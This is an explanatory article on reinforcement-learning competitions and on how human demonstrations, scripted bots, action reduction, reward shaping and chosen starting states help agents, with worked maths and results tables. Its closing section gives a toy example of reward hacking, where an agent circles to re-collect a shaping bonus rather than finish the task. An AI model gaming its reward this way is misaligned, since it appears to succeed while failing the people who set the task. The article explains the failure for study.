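# Human demonstrations and built-in knowledge versus learning from scratch in reinforcement-learning competitions

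## Reinforcement learning, its competitions and the kinds of outside help

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers compare methods in public competitions, many of which use video games. The entries that get furthest often also rely on help added by their makers, such as recordings of human play, extra rewards, a shorter list of actions or rules written by hand. This help raises scores but makes it harder to tell what the learning itself contributed.

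### Learning from reward

The program that makes the decisions is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the image on a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's *policy*. It is usually a neural network, and learning consists of adjusting the network's weights so that its choices bring in more reward. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes the goal as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected sum of rewards:

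$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R(s_t, a_t) \,\middle|\, s_0\right]$$

Here $s_0$ is the state in which an episode (one run of the task) begins, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward function, and the expectation averages over chance in both the policy and the environment. The formula applies to any policy, whether learned or written by hand, and a contest score is roughly an estimate of the policy's value $V_\pi$.

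A small grid world illustrates the difficulty. Farama Foundation's *Door Key* describes a room with a key, a locked door and a green goal square behind the door. The agent can turn left or right, move forward, pick something up or toggle a door; the "drop" and "done" actions also exist but have no use here. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so a faster agent earns more, and failure earns 0. The agent gets no reward before that, even for taking the key or unlocking the door, as *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

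An untrained network acts more or less at random. To earn any reward, it has to reach the key, pick it up, carry it to the door, open the door and cross to the goal, all by chance and before time runs out. If it stops a few squares short of the goal, its reward is 0, the same as for spinning on the spot, so the learning algorithm has no signal to favor the near miss. This problem is called *sparse reward*. The reward is zero for almost every state and action, so random play seldom earns any.

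Agents therefore have to explore by trying actions whose results they cannot yet predict, giving up some of the reward they could collect now. In one simple method Murphy describes, the agent takes the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability. This works when a single random action is enough to uncover something good, but it works badly when the reward lies behind a long chain of steps. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a test of this called "deep sea", in which the agent must make the right choice between two actions N times in a row. Random play succeeds with probability 2<sup>−N</sup> per episode, which is about one in a thousand for N = 10 and one in a million for N = 20. Mistakes matter less in Door Key, where a wrong turn only wastes time. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) uses the term "deep exploration"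 for what such tasks require, which is choosing an action partly because it leads to a position where the agent can learn more later.

An agent can also find the reward during training and still fail to learn to reach it reliably. In the deep-sea experiments of *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026), each training run lasted 12,000 episodes. At depth 12, A2C, a common algorithm, found the reward in all 15 runs and ended with a success rate of 0.889. At depth 14, it still found the reward in 12 of 15 runs, but its success rate at the end of training was zero. Outside help can lead the agent to the reward or help it retain what it learns from finding it, and a final score does not distinguish these effects.

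### How a competition works

The organisers of a competition fix the environment and the scoring rule, and teams compete to build the best agent. If everyone trained and tested on the same level, an agent could win by memorising a route. Many contests prevent this with *procedural generation*, in which an algorithm builds a different level from each number, or *seed*. The same seed always gives the same level. Teams train their agents on some seeds, the organisers test them on others that they keep secret, and the results appear on a public leaderboard.

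How much a hidden seed tests depends on what varies with it. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) describes a benchmark made by the game-engine company Unity and sets out three grades of difficulty for it. An agent can be tested on the same tower it trained on, on five new seeds after training on 100 (weak generalisation), or on new seeds drawn in a visual style it has never met (strong generalisation). A rule such as "take keys to locked doors" holds in all three cases, so hidden seeds can reveal that an agent has memorised levels but not that its designer built in knowledge of the game.

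A team that can submit to a leaderboard repeatedly may also fit its agent to the test. The organisers of the 2026 RoboEval Challenge, a robot-learning contest, allowed two uploads a day, forbade tuning on the published seeds and re-ran the top entries on unpublished seeds before giving awards, according to the winning entry's report, *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026).

What a team submits matters even more for this subject. In most contests it is a trained agent, and the organisers can measure how well it plays but cannot tell from its play where its behaviour came from. Teams can instead submit training code, which the organisers run themselves to produce the agent they score. *NeurIPS 2022 Competition* (2022) describes a simulated-driving contest that used both methods. One track scored submitted agents on withheld data, and in the other the organisers retrained agents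 from the teams' code. Houghton, Milani and colleagues (2020) had argued for retraining in *Guaranteeing Reproducibility in Deep Learning Competitions*, on the grounds that the best entries tend to rely on *domain knowledge*, meaning what designers know about the particular task, which is of little use elsewhere. Because retraining is expensive, they retrained only the entries that reached the second round of their own contest, MineRL.

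### Three contests

Unity ran the Obstacle Tower Challenge between February and July 2019. The agent climbs a tower floor by floor against a timer, through rooms that may hold pits, enemies, block-pushing puzzles, or a key to a locked door elsewhere on the floor. It sees a 168 × 168 pixel colour image, the number of keys it holds and the time left, and it picks one of 54 combinations of walking, sidestepping, turning the camera and jumping. Completing a floor earns 1 point. A denser reward setting adds 0.1 for opening a door, solving a puzzle or picking up a key, and Juliani and colleagues used it in their trials because their agents had learned little without it. Locked doors first appear on floor 5 and pose the Door Key problem in three dimensions. Under Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge Official Rules*, teams submitted trained agents, which were ranked by the average floor they reached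 in five towers whose seeds the teams did not have, with doors and keys breaking ties. The tower had 25 floors in the first round and 100 in the second.

MineRL Diamond, held each year from 2019 to 2021, used Minecraft, an open-world game of gathering materials and making tools. The agent starts at a random spot in a random world and has to obtain a diamond, which requires a long sequence of intermediate items. It sees a 64 × 64 image and its own inventory, acts 20 times a second, and has at most 18,000 steps, or fifteen minutes of play. The organisers also gave every team a large set of recorded human games. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022), in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, list the rewards, each of which the agent can earn once per episode:

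| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---:|---:|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

A team's score is its agent's average over 100 episodes. The diamond makes up about 65 per cent of the 1,571 points available, and finding one in a single episode out of 100 adds just over ten points to the average. An agent that makes a wooden pickaxe every time and then gets stuck scores 19. An average of that size can come from steady early progress or from a few episodes that get much further, and the two can be distinguished only by checking which items the agent obtained in each episode. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample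 Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) describes how the 2019 finalists handed in training code, which the organisers ran from random weights with a *sample budget*, or cap on steps in the environment, of 8 million. By 2021 there were two tracks. The research track kept the retraining and the cap, while the intro track accepted trained agents built by almost any means.

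The NetHack Challenge ran from June to October 2021. NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s, drawn in text characters, in which the player must go down through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and climb out again, a victory that players call ascension. Death is permanent, and the next game begins in a new dungeon. Facebook AI's *Launching the NetHack Challenge at NeurIPS 2021* (2021) invited agents made by any method, with no limit on training. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents had 113 possible actions, covering the full keyboard, and that the starting character changed from game to game, so agents could not specialize in one role. Each entry played 512 test games during development and 4,096 in the final phase. The organizers ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median in-game score, then by mean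 score, and gave separate prizes for agents with and without neural networks. No entry ascended, so the median score decided the order. That score is an imperfect measure of progress because, although points usually accompany good play, some expert players try to ascend with as few as possible.

### Where outside help enters

Help can reach an agent at six points, and the Door Key grid is small enough to show each of them.

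Data is the most familiar kind of outside help. A *demonstration* is a recording of observations and actions from a human player or an existing program. In this example, it would show somebody fetching the key, opening the door and walking to the goal. The agent can train to predict the demonstrator's action in each situation, which is called *behavioural cloning*. The designer can also add the recordings to the *replay buffer*, the store of past experience from which some algorithms draw their training examples. Unity's *Announcing Obstacle Tower Challenge winners and open source release* reports that the winner, Alex Nichol, had his agent clone human play before he turned to reinforcement learning, and that Songbin Choi, who came third, kept adding recorded games to the buffer during training.

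A designer can instead change the reward. In Door Key, adding a reward of 0.1 for the key and another 0.1 for the door would give the agent intermediate rewards on the way to a distant goal, a practice known as *reward shaping*. The line between the task and outside help is partly a convention. MineRL's organisers already reward planks and pickaxes on the way to the diamond, so every entrant starts with intermediate rewards that Door Key lacks, and only the rewards a team adds count as its own help.

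Designers can also help an agent by changing its actions or observations. *Action reduction* removes actions known to be useless, and it requires no change to the learning algorithm. In Door Key, removing "drop" and "done" leaves five of the seven actions, which makes any particular sequence of ten useful actions about 29 times more likely under uniformly random play. On the observation side, a designer might add an input that shows whether the agent holds the key. Nichol did something similar on a larger scale with a separately trained classifier, which recognised boxes, doors and other objects and gave the agent a record of what it had seen over the last 50 steps.

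Designers can also write the behaviour itself. A rule such as "if holding the key and facing the door, toggle" takes one line of code, and the agent no longer has to discover that step. A *scripted agent*, or symbolic bot, consists entirely of such rules. Teams often combine rules with learning. Hambro and colleagues describe a NetHack team called RAPH that wrote rules to decide when to eat, explore or fight, and trained a neural network for the fighting. In MineRL's 2021 intro track, a team called X3 scripted every stage except chopping down trees.

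The choice of starting state is an easily overlooked form of outside help. If the agent starts in front of the door already holding the key, even random play will reach the goal fairly often. Once the agent succeeds reliably, the designer can move the start back towards the key. Obstacle Tower made the start simple to change, since its first release already let users choose the floor on which an episode began, according to Unity's *Obstacle Tower Challenge round 2 begins today*.

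The last kind of outside help is *pretraining*, in which the network's initial weights come from earlier training on other material instead of being random. The MineRL team SneakySquids started from GPT-2, a language model trained on text, and trained it further to imitate expert Minecraft players. By 2026 the winner of the RoboEval Challenge was building on a ready-made robot policy, π<sub>0.5</sub>.

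These routes overlap. When Nichol cloned human play and then improved the result by reinforcement learning, the recordings served as training data and then supplied the initial weights. A single entry may also use several kinds of help at once, which makes it hard to tell what its success shows about the learning method, because the score measures the whole policy. Kanervisto and colleagues observe that one if-then statement can handle crafting in Minecraft, while finding and felling a tree is hard to program and learning has done better at it. Learning may therefore contribute very different amounts to two agents with equal scores.

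The direct way to find out what a component contributes is an *ablation*, which removes the component and measures the change in performance. Contest deadlines leave little time for ablations. Compscience.org, the team that came second in Obstacle Tower, combined a reduced action set, a reshaped reward and a scheme for concentrating practice on selected floors. Unity reports that the team ran out of time to assess what each had contributed.

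## How agents learn from recorded human play

The winners of the Obstacle Tower Challenge and of the first MineRL contest both trained their agents partly on recorded human play. An agent can just copy the recordings, copy them first and then switch to reinforcement learning, use reinforcement learning while staying close to the copied behaviour, or mix the recorded steps in with its own experience. The choice matters because copying first and then switching to reinforcement learning, the most obvious combination, has failed in several experiments.

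### Behavioural cloning

Behavioural cloning treats play as a labelling problem. Each recorded step supplies an observation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the player took, and the network learns to give that action a high probability. With $N$ recorded steps and network weights $\theta$, training minimises

$$L_{BC}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

A step adds 0.69 to the sum if the policy gives the human's action a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives a probability of 0.01, so the largest corrections come where the policy was unlikely to do what the human did. For continuous actions, such as the position of a robot's gripper, the squared difference between the policy's action and the human's usually replaces the logarithm. The formula doesn't include reward, so the method works even when rewards are sparse. In Door Key, every successful recording includes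 the step that picks up the key, so the agent doesn't have to discover that step by chance.

The weakness is that the loss covers only situations the demonstrator met. During play the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. One slip can take it somewhere that no recording shows, where its training offers little guidance and another slip is more likely. Suppose that the agent goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step on familiar ground and never recovers afterwards. The expected number of steps it spends off course in an episode of $T$ steps is then

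$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right] \le \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, this comes to about 37 steps, whereas an agent that recovered at once from every slip would lose only one. When slips are rare, doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the loss for an agent that never recovers but only doubles it for one that recovers at once. Most games fall between these two cases. A skilled demonstrator can increase the loss, because a player who never gets stuck in a corner leaves no recording of how to get out of one.

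In one remedy, called DAgger, the learner plays and an expert specifies what to do in the situations it reaches. Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki (2020) explain in *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* that they could not use it for their MineRL entry because they had no expert to ask and the rules forbade extra data. Their entry learned by cloning alone and came fifth in 2019. They also had to guard against causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the right action but isn't the reason for it. For instance, a network that sees past frames can predict a human's actions quite well by continuing whatever the human was already doing. The team found that past frames made its cloned agents worse in both Minecraft and Obstacle Tower, and gave the network only the current frame.

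Rare actions caused a different problem. Crafting a wooden pickaxe accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the recorded actions, but an agent cannot get further without it. The loss penalises a missed crafting step no more than a missed turn of the camera. To the team's surprise, the agents did learn some rare actions, and chose to craft the pickaxe more than half the time when they had the materials. But after gathering wood and making a crafting table, they seldom put the table down, which blocked every later step. When the team hard-coded the crafting actions, the scores of three agents trained with identical code rose by 30, 37 and 92 per cent.

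Kanervisto and colleagues found that a cloned agent's average reward varied between 9.5 and 13.1 depending on when they stopped training, with no consistent improvement after two million updates. Cloning has a reputation for stability because it is ordinary supervised learning, but a single score for a cloned agent needs as much caution as a single reinforcement-learning run.

### From a cloned policy to a better one

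A cloned agent copies its demonstrator's mistakes and adds some of its own. Reinforcement learning can correct both, since it favors actions that lead to more reward. The simplest method is to start with the cloned network and keep training it on the task's reward.

Agents can sometimes reach human-level performance by copying human play and then improving through reinforcement learning. *Combining imitation and deep reinforcement learning to human-level performance* (2022) describes a virtual foraging task with sparse rewards. The researchers collected 50 human runs and cloned a separate policy from each. None of the cloned policies matched human results. After at most ten million steps of reinforcement learning, the success rate was 78 per cent measured against the average human and 62 per cent against the participant each agent had copied. The 2026 RoboEval winner also began with a ready-made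 policy and improved it by reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning can also wipe out what an agent has learned by cloning human play. Many algorithms train two networks together, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. Cloning trains only the actor, so when reinforcement learning begins, the critic's estimates are close to noise, and training adjusts the actor to fit them. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, saw this with a simulated robot arm that had to stack blocks. The cloned behaviour disappeared in the first round of training, and the finished agent did no better than cloning alone. Training the critic beforehand on stored data did not solve the problem.

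In *Integrating Behavior Cloning and Reinforcement Learning for Improved Performance*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2019) studied the components of this combination one at a time, using human demonstrations and a simulated lunar lander. Their full method first trains the actor and critic on the demonstrations, then keeps the cloning loss throughout reinforcement learning. They compared it with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm for continuous actions.

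| Training | Average reward |
|---|---:|
| Cloning only | −49 |
| Cloning, then DDPG | −57 |
| DDPG without demonstrations | 153 |
| Full method | 262 |
| Full method without the initial training on demonstrations | 253 |
| Full method without the cloning loss | −106 |

Cloning followed by DDPG did worse than DDPG without human demonstrations. In the full method, the head start made little difference in the long run, since an agent without it began badly but caught up after several hundred thousand steps. When the researchers removed the cloning loss instead, the agent started well, but its performance later collapsed several times even though it still had the demonstrations to train on. The exact figures deserve little weight because each method had only three runs and the results without the cloning loss varied enormously. The lander normally receives a reward at every step. When the researchers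 withheld it until the end of the episode, DDPG alone made almost no progress, while the full method learned much as before.

### Nichol's Obstacle Tower agent and the KL penalty

Alex Nichol dealt with the same problem in his winning Obstacle Tower Challenge entry by keeping the agent close to its cloned policy throughout reinforcement learning. He built the entry in stages.

Nichol first trained the object classifier. *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues, 2020) explains that the classifier's outputs went into a 50-step record, which also held the rewards received, the actions taken and whether the agent had the key. A door therefore stayed in the record for a while after it went out of view. Nichol also tried feeding in the classifier's internal features instead of its outputs, without success. Next he trained a policy, $\pi_0$, to imitate human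 demonstrations. Finally, he trained the agent on the game's reward with "prierarchy", his variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy in small, bounded steps.

Standard PPO includes an *entropy bonus*. The entropy of a policy, $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log\pi(a \mid s)$, is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions and zero when it always picks the same one. A bonus for entropy stops the agent from settling on one action too early. Nichol replaced it with a term based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

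$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}$$

This is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours actions that $\pi_0$ considers unlikely. *Behavior Prior* gives a general objective of this kind, in which the agent pays the penalty at every step. With a weight $\beta$ to set its strength and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, the agent maximises

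$$J = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\,\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The entropy bonus is the special case in which the reference policy knows nothing. Let $u$ choose uniformly among $|A|$ actions, so that $u(a) = 1/|A|$ for each. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, u) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s) + \log|A| = \log|A| - H(\pi)$$

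Since $\log|A|$ is a constant, a penalty for diverging from uniform play has the same effect on training as a bonus for entropy. Ordinary PPO therefore pulls the agent towards random button-pressing, whereas Nichol's version pulls it towards something a human might do. In Obstacle Tower, which has 54 actions, a policy that always takes the same action has a divergence of $\log 54 \approx 3.99$ from uniform play, whichever action it is. But if the cloned policy gives walking forward a probability of 0.9 in some corridor and jumping backwards 0.001, the divergence from the cloned policy there is 0.11 for always walking forward and 6.9 for always jumping backwards.

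The reward can still overrule the human. Take a single decision in which action $a$ is worth $Q(s,a)$. The policy that best trades this value against the penalty is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big)$$

In the corridor example, jumping backwards becomes as likely as walking forward only if its value is about $6.8\beta$ higher. The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the agent stays to its demonstrator. If $\pi_0$ gave an action a probability of exactly zero, the agent could never learn to take it, though the usual kind of network never outputs an exact zero.

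Learning from recorded human play matters most when success takes a long, exact sequence of moves, as in the box-pushing puzzle that first appears on floor 10. An agent that tries variations on a human solution sometimes solves the puzzle and gets a reward to learn from, which almost never happens with variations on random play. Pleines and colleagues attribute the agent's success on that puzzle to this method.

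KL divergence is not symmetric, and neither their description nor Unity's gives the order of the two policies in Nichol's term. The order used above is the natural reading because the method replaces the entropy bonus, and this order includes that bonus as a special case. The reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, would penalise the agent for giving up any action the cloned policy might take. Up to a constant, it equals the cloning loss with $\pi_0$ as the teacher.

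Unity's account includes no run without the penalty, so how much it added to Nichol's result is unknown. He tried to learn a policy from scratch and gave up, but that attempt used an evolutionary algorithm, CMA-ES, so it differed in both method and data. The runner-up, Compscience.org, used similar KL terms on the first floors and dropped them on higher floors.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

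Some algorithms can learn directly from steps that another player took. They estimate a value $Q(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a stored step with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, they move $Q(s,a)$ towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$. This update does not depend on who chose the action, so the replay buffer can hold recordings alongside the agent's own experience.

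When an agent learns from a Door Key recording that ends on the green square, the first updates raise the value of the final move. Later updates raise the value of the move before it, and eventually that of picking up the key. The agent can thus learn that the key is worth having before it has ever picked one up itself.

Recordings consist mostly of sensible actions, though, and say little about the alternatives. The network still produces a value for every action the human did not take, and some of these untested guesses will be too high. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD) counters this with an additional loss on the recorded steps. With $a_E$ for the human's action,

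$$J_E = \max_a\big[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E,a)\big] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $\ell$ is zero for the human's own action and a positive margin for any other. The loss disappears only when the human's action beats every alternative by that margin. As Goecks and colleagues summarise the method, DQfD combines this with updates that look one step ahead and updates that look several steps ahead, the latter of which carry a distant reward back faster.

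Nair and colleagues object that the margin can make it impossible to improve on the demonstrator, because it ranks the human's action first even where something better exists. Their alternative, the *Q-filter*, applies a cloning loss only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the agent's own:

$$L = \sum_i \big\|\pi(s_i) - a_i\big\|^2\,\mathbf{1}\big[Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big]$$

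The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the condition holds and zero otherwise, so the recordings stop influencing the agent wherever it has found something better. The researchers tested this on the block-stacking task with 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. They had discarded more than half of their attempts because they knocked the tower over. The agent received a reward for stacking two or three blocks only when every block was in place, but for four blocks the reward rose with each one placed.

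| Blocks | Cloning only | Reinforcement learning only | Cloning, then reinforcement learning | Demonstrations used throughout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 65% | 0% | 65% | 99% |
| 3 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 91% |

This is among the clearest evidence in the field that human data can make the difference between failure and success. The robot, the task and the basic algorithm stayed the same, and the gaps between methods are too large to be due to chance, even though each method had only five runs with three blocks and two runs with four.

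When the researchers kept the recordings in the buffer but removed the cloning loss, the agent took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never learned to stack four. It would add one block and then stop, since another attempt might knock over what it had already built. The recorded steps included the higher rewards for taller towers, but only the cloning loss pushed the agent to keep building. The Q-filter sped up learning with three blocks and gave mixed results on longer tasks. Every reinforcement-learning run also used *hindsight experience replay*, which stores a failed attempt a second time as if the target had been where the blocks ended up. When the researchers removed it from their own method, success on three blocks fell to zero, even with demonstrations.

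The mix of human and agent data also matters. Goecks and colleagues drew 25 per cent of each training batch from demonstrations. When they instead chose the steps with the largest prediction errors, training on the sparse-reward version of the lander task broke down after about 1.3 million steps. Unity reports that Songbin Choi, who relied on a mix of human and agent data in Obstacle Tower, found human play "brutally expensive" to collect, but that it saved simulation time.

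### Rewards for matching the demonstrator

Another family of methods turns the recordings into a reward. Soft Q Imitation Learning (SQIL) uses the simplest rule, giving each recorded human step a reward of 1 and each of the agent's own steps a reward of 0. The agent learns values from a mixture of the two and ignores the game's actual reward. Unlike cloning, this gives the agent an incentive to return to the recorded states after straying from them, because the values account for future rewards and the reward is attached to those states. However, the agent must play the game to learn.

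Adversarial methods also learn the reward. In Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), a second network, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish human steps from the agent's, and the agent gets more reward when the discriminator classifies its steps as human. The discriminator has to keep learning as the agent changes, so the reward keeps changing too. Two contest entries are known to have tried this approach, and neither did especially well with it. Nichol experimented with GAIL for Obstacle Tower and abandoned it, and the MineRL team TD240, which took its reward from a discriminator, finished sixth in 2019.

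In Obstacle Tower the game already defines success, and a recording shows one way to achieve it. If the human takes a detour, reinforcement learning can cut it out. Cloning, SQIL and GAIL instead treat the human's behaviour as the standard, detours included. MineRL BASALT, a sister contest, set tasks that have no reward function, such as building a house in Minecraft, so the recordings also had to show what was wanted. *Inverse reinforcement learning* goes further and tries to infer from the behaviour which reward the demonstrator was pursuing.

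The harm from poor demonstrations depends on how they are used. In another of Nair and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to slide a puck to a target out of the robot's reach. Only 7 of the 100 human demonstrations succeeded, yet the agent learned about twice as fast with them as without, because the reward came from the task rather than the demonstrations. An agent that only copied the demonstrations would have learned mostly to miss. Poor demonstrations can still do harm when there is a separate reward. Stork (2026) notes that sparse, flawed or ill-matched demonstrations can degrade reinforcement learning, and proposes a method that builds several reference policies from the data and estimates how well each suits the task.

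### MineRL 2019

The first MineRL contest put many of these methods side by side. The cap of 8 million frames amounts to roughly 110 hours of play, and Milani and colleagues report that the organisers retrained each final entry for up to six days, with block textures the teams had never seen and an altered set of actions. The nine best entries were:

| Team | Score | Use of human recordings | Reinforcement learning |
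|---|---:|---|---|
| CDS | 61.61 | Separate demonstration buffer | Deep Q-network |
| mc_rl | 42.41 | All training | None |
| i4DS | 40.80 | Cloning before practice | Yes |
| CraftRL | 23.81 | Cloning of the part that chooses between skills | Yes |
| UEFDRL | 17.90 | All training | None |
| TD240 | 15.19 | Discriminator as reward | Soft actor-critic |
| LAIR | 14.73 | Pretraining | Yes |
| Elytra | 8.25 | None | Rainbow, a form of deep Q-learning |
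| karolisram | 7.87 | None | PPO |

None of the nine teams found a diamond, but the seven that used human data finished ahead of the two that did not. The lowest average score, 7.87, was only slightly more than the 7 points an agent would get by making a crafting table in every game and then stopping (1 for the log, 2 for the planks and 4 for the table). The winning team, CDS, combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning and varied the proportion of human examples during training. The second-placed team's agent did not interact with the game during training.

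The teams in this table differed in much besides their use of demonstrations, so comparing their scores can't establish how much demonstrations helped. The top four all used hierarchical methods, which divide a task into smaller skills and learn when to use each. The bottom two lightly modified standard algorithms that the organisers had supplied. The strongest sign that other differences mattered is that mc_rl and UEFDRL both learned from human recordings alone, yet their scores are 24.5 points apart, a wider gap than the 19.2 points between first and second place. CDS itself had scored only 29.62 in the first round, under different conditions. To isolate the effect of demonstrations, an ablation would have retrained CDS's own code with an empty demonstration buffer and everything else unchanged.

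Human knowledge may also have influenced the agents that trained on reward alone, because all nine teams shortened the list of actions, and one way to do so was to drop those that human experts almost never used. The sample budget of eight million frames was also very small for reinforcement learning without demonstrations, whereas Compscience.org trained its Obstacle Tower agent for 10 billion steps. The MineRL result is good evidence that recordings help when practice is scarce, which is what the contest set out to encourage. It is much weaker evidence of what PPO could do in Minecraft with a thousand times the experience.

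AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, offers a comparison at far larger scale. *Learning a Behavioral Repertoire from Demonstrations* (2019) explains that a model trained by imitation was the starting point for a league in which agents played and learned from one another. In an ablation DeepMind reported in its 2019 *Nature* article, agents trained without human data were much weaker. Because the rest of the system stayed the same, this result supports the claim that human data caused the improvement, which the MineRL table cannot do, but only for that system and that amount of training.

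### Scripted bots as demonstrators

The demonstrator can also be a program. In Bot Bowl, a contest based on the fantasy-football board game Blood Bowl, a scripted bot can supply as many games as needed. The game is hard for an untrained agent because a player moves up to 11 pieces per turn and a single failed move can end the turn. In 350,000 games between random players, nobody scored a touchdown. An earlier entry trained by reinforcement learning on gradually harder tasks beat a random player only 70 per cent of the time and never beat the scripted bot.

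Pezzotti (2021), in *MimicBot*, describes the agent that won the third Bot Bowl. It began by cloning the scripted bot from 400,000 recorded decisions, taken from 200 games that the bot played against itself. When Pezzotti switched to reinforcement learning, using the actor-critic algorithm A2C, the policy collapsed until it could neither win nor score. The cause was again a critic that had learned nothing during cloning. His fix was to alternate 40 updates of reinforcement learning with 40 of cloning, and to stop the cloning only after 12 million steps. He then had the agent play mostly against itself and, for the final version, added hand-written rules. Each version played 300 games against the scripted bot:

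| Version | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cloned policy | 61 | 99 | 140 |
| With reinforcement learning | 114 | 97 | 89 |
| With self-play | 126 | 97 | 77 |
| With hand-written rules (advanced version) | 188 | 77 | 35 |

Reinforcement learning clearly improved on the cloned policy. It is less certain than Pezzotti suggests that it also surpassed the teacher, the scripted bot, at that stage. When two copies of the scripted bot played each other, one won 69 games and the other 112, a larger margin than the 114 to 89 in the table. The decisive lead over the scripted bot came with the hand-written rules, which chose the obvious dice results and ruled out certain risky attacks. Still, the agent did discover things for itself, such as passing, which it used after self-play and the scripted bot never attempted.

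Training an agent to imitate a scripted bot turns the script's hand-written knowledge into data. MimicBot's first 400,000 training examples came from a script written to play Blood Bowl, although the network that learned from them contained no hand-written rules. A contest that bans scripted behaviour but accepts any demonstrations would still allow agents to learn from that knowledge.

Scripts are still useful where reinforcement learning is weak. RAISocketAI, a deep-reinforcement-learning agent, won the 2023 contest in microRTS, a small real-time strategy game. *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces* (2024) compares it with LISS, a method that searches for strategies written as short programs, on two maps for which RAISocketAI had trained. RAISocketAI did better on the small map because it could control individual units precisely in combat, which the programs' simple language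 cannot express. LISS won every game on the larger map. Alessandro Mazza's bot TMA won the 2024 contest, according to *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026).

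## Extra rewards and chosen starting points

Recorded play helps an agent reach rewards it would almost never find by chance. Without recordings, a designer can get a similar effect by adding rewards for intermediate steps, known as reward shaping, or by starting the agent closer to the goal. Both methods cut one long search into shorter ones. However, an agent may earn more by collecting the added rewards repeatedly than by finishing the task.

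### How a bonus shortens the search

In a simple example, a room of 7 × 7 squares has a door in the middle of the top wall. The agent stands at the left end of the middle row, with a box on the square to its right. A target is three squares to the right of the box, and the door is open only while the box is on the target. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it pushes the box by walking into it. The agent gets a reward of 1 for going through the door, which ends the episode, and no reward for anything else.

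The shortest solution takes seven moves. Three moves right push the box onto the target, and four moves up lead out through the door. If an episode lasts only seven moves, no other sequence works, so random play succeeds with probability 4<sup>−7</sup>, or once in 16,384 episodes.

If the designer adds a bonus of 0.1 for pushing the box onto the target, random play earns it at least once in 64 episodes on average, because only the first three moves have to be right. An agent that has learned those three moves then needs four more, which it finds by chance once in 256 episodes. If a single success were enough to learn from, the search would take about 320 episodes at most. Real algorithms need many successes, but the bonus still saves time because it makes the two search times add instead of multiply.

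Booth, Knox and colleagues write that a reward exactly matching the true goal is often too sparse to learn from, so experts usually replace it with a denser one found by trial and error.

### When circling pays better than finishing

The trouble starts if the bonus is available more than once. Remove the seven-move limit and discount later rewards by a factor of γ = 0.99 per move. After pushing the box onto the target, the agent can push it one square too far, walk round to the other side and push it back. This takes six moves and earns the bonus again. An agent that goes straight to the door collects

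$$0.1\,\gamma^2 + \gamma^6 \approx 1.04$$

while an agent that shuffles the box back and forth for ever collects

$$0.1\,\gamma^2\,(1+\gamma^6+\gamma^{12}+\dots) = \frac{0.1\,\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^6} \approx 1.67$$

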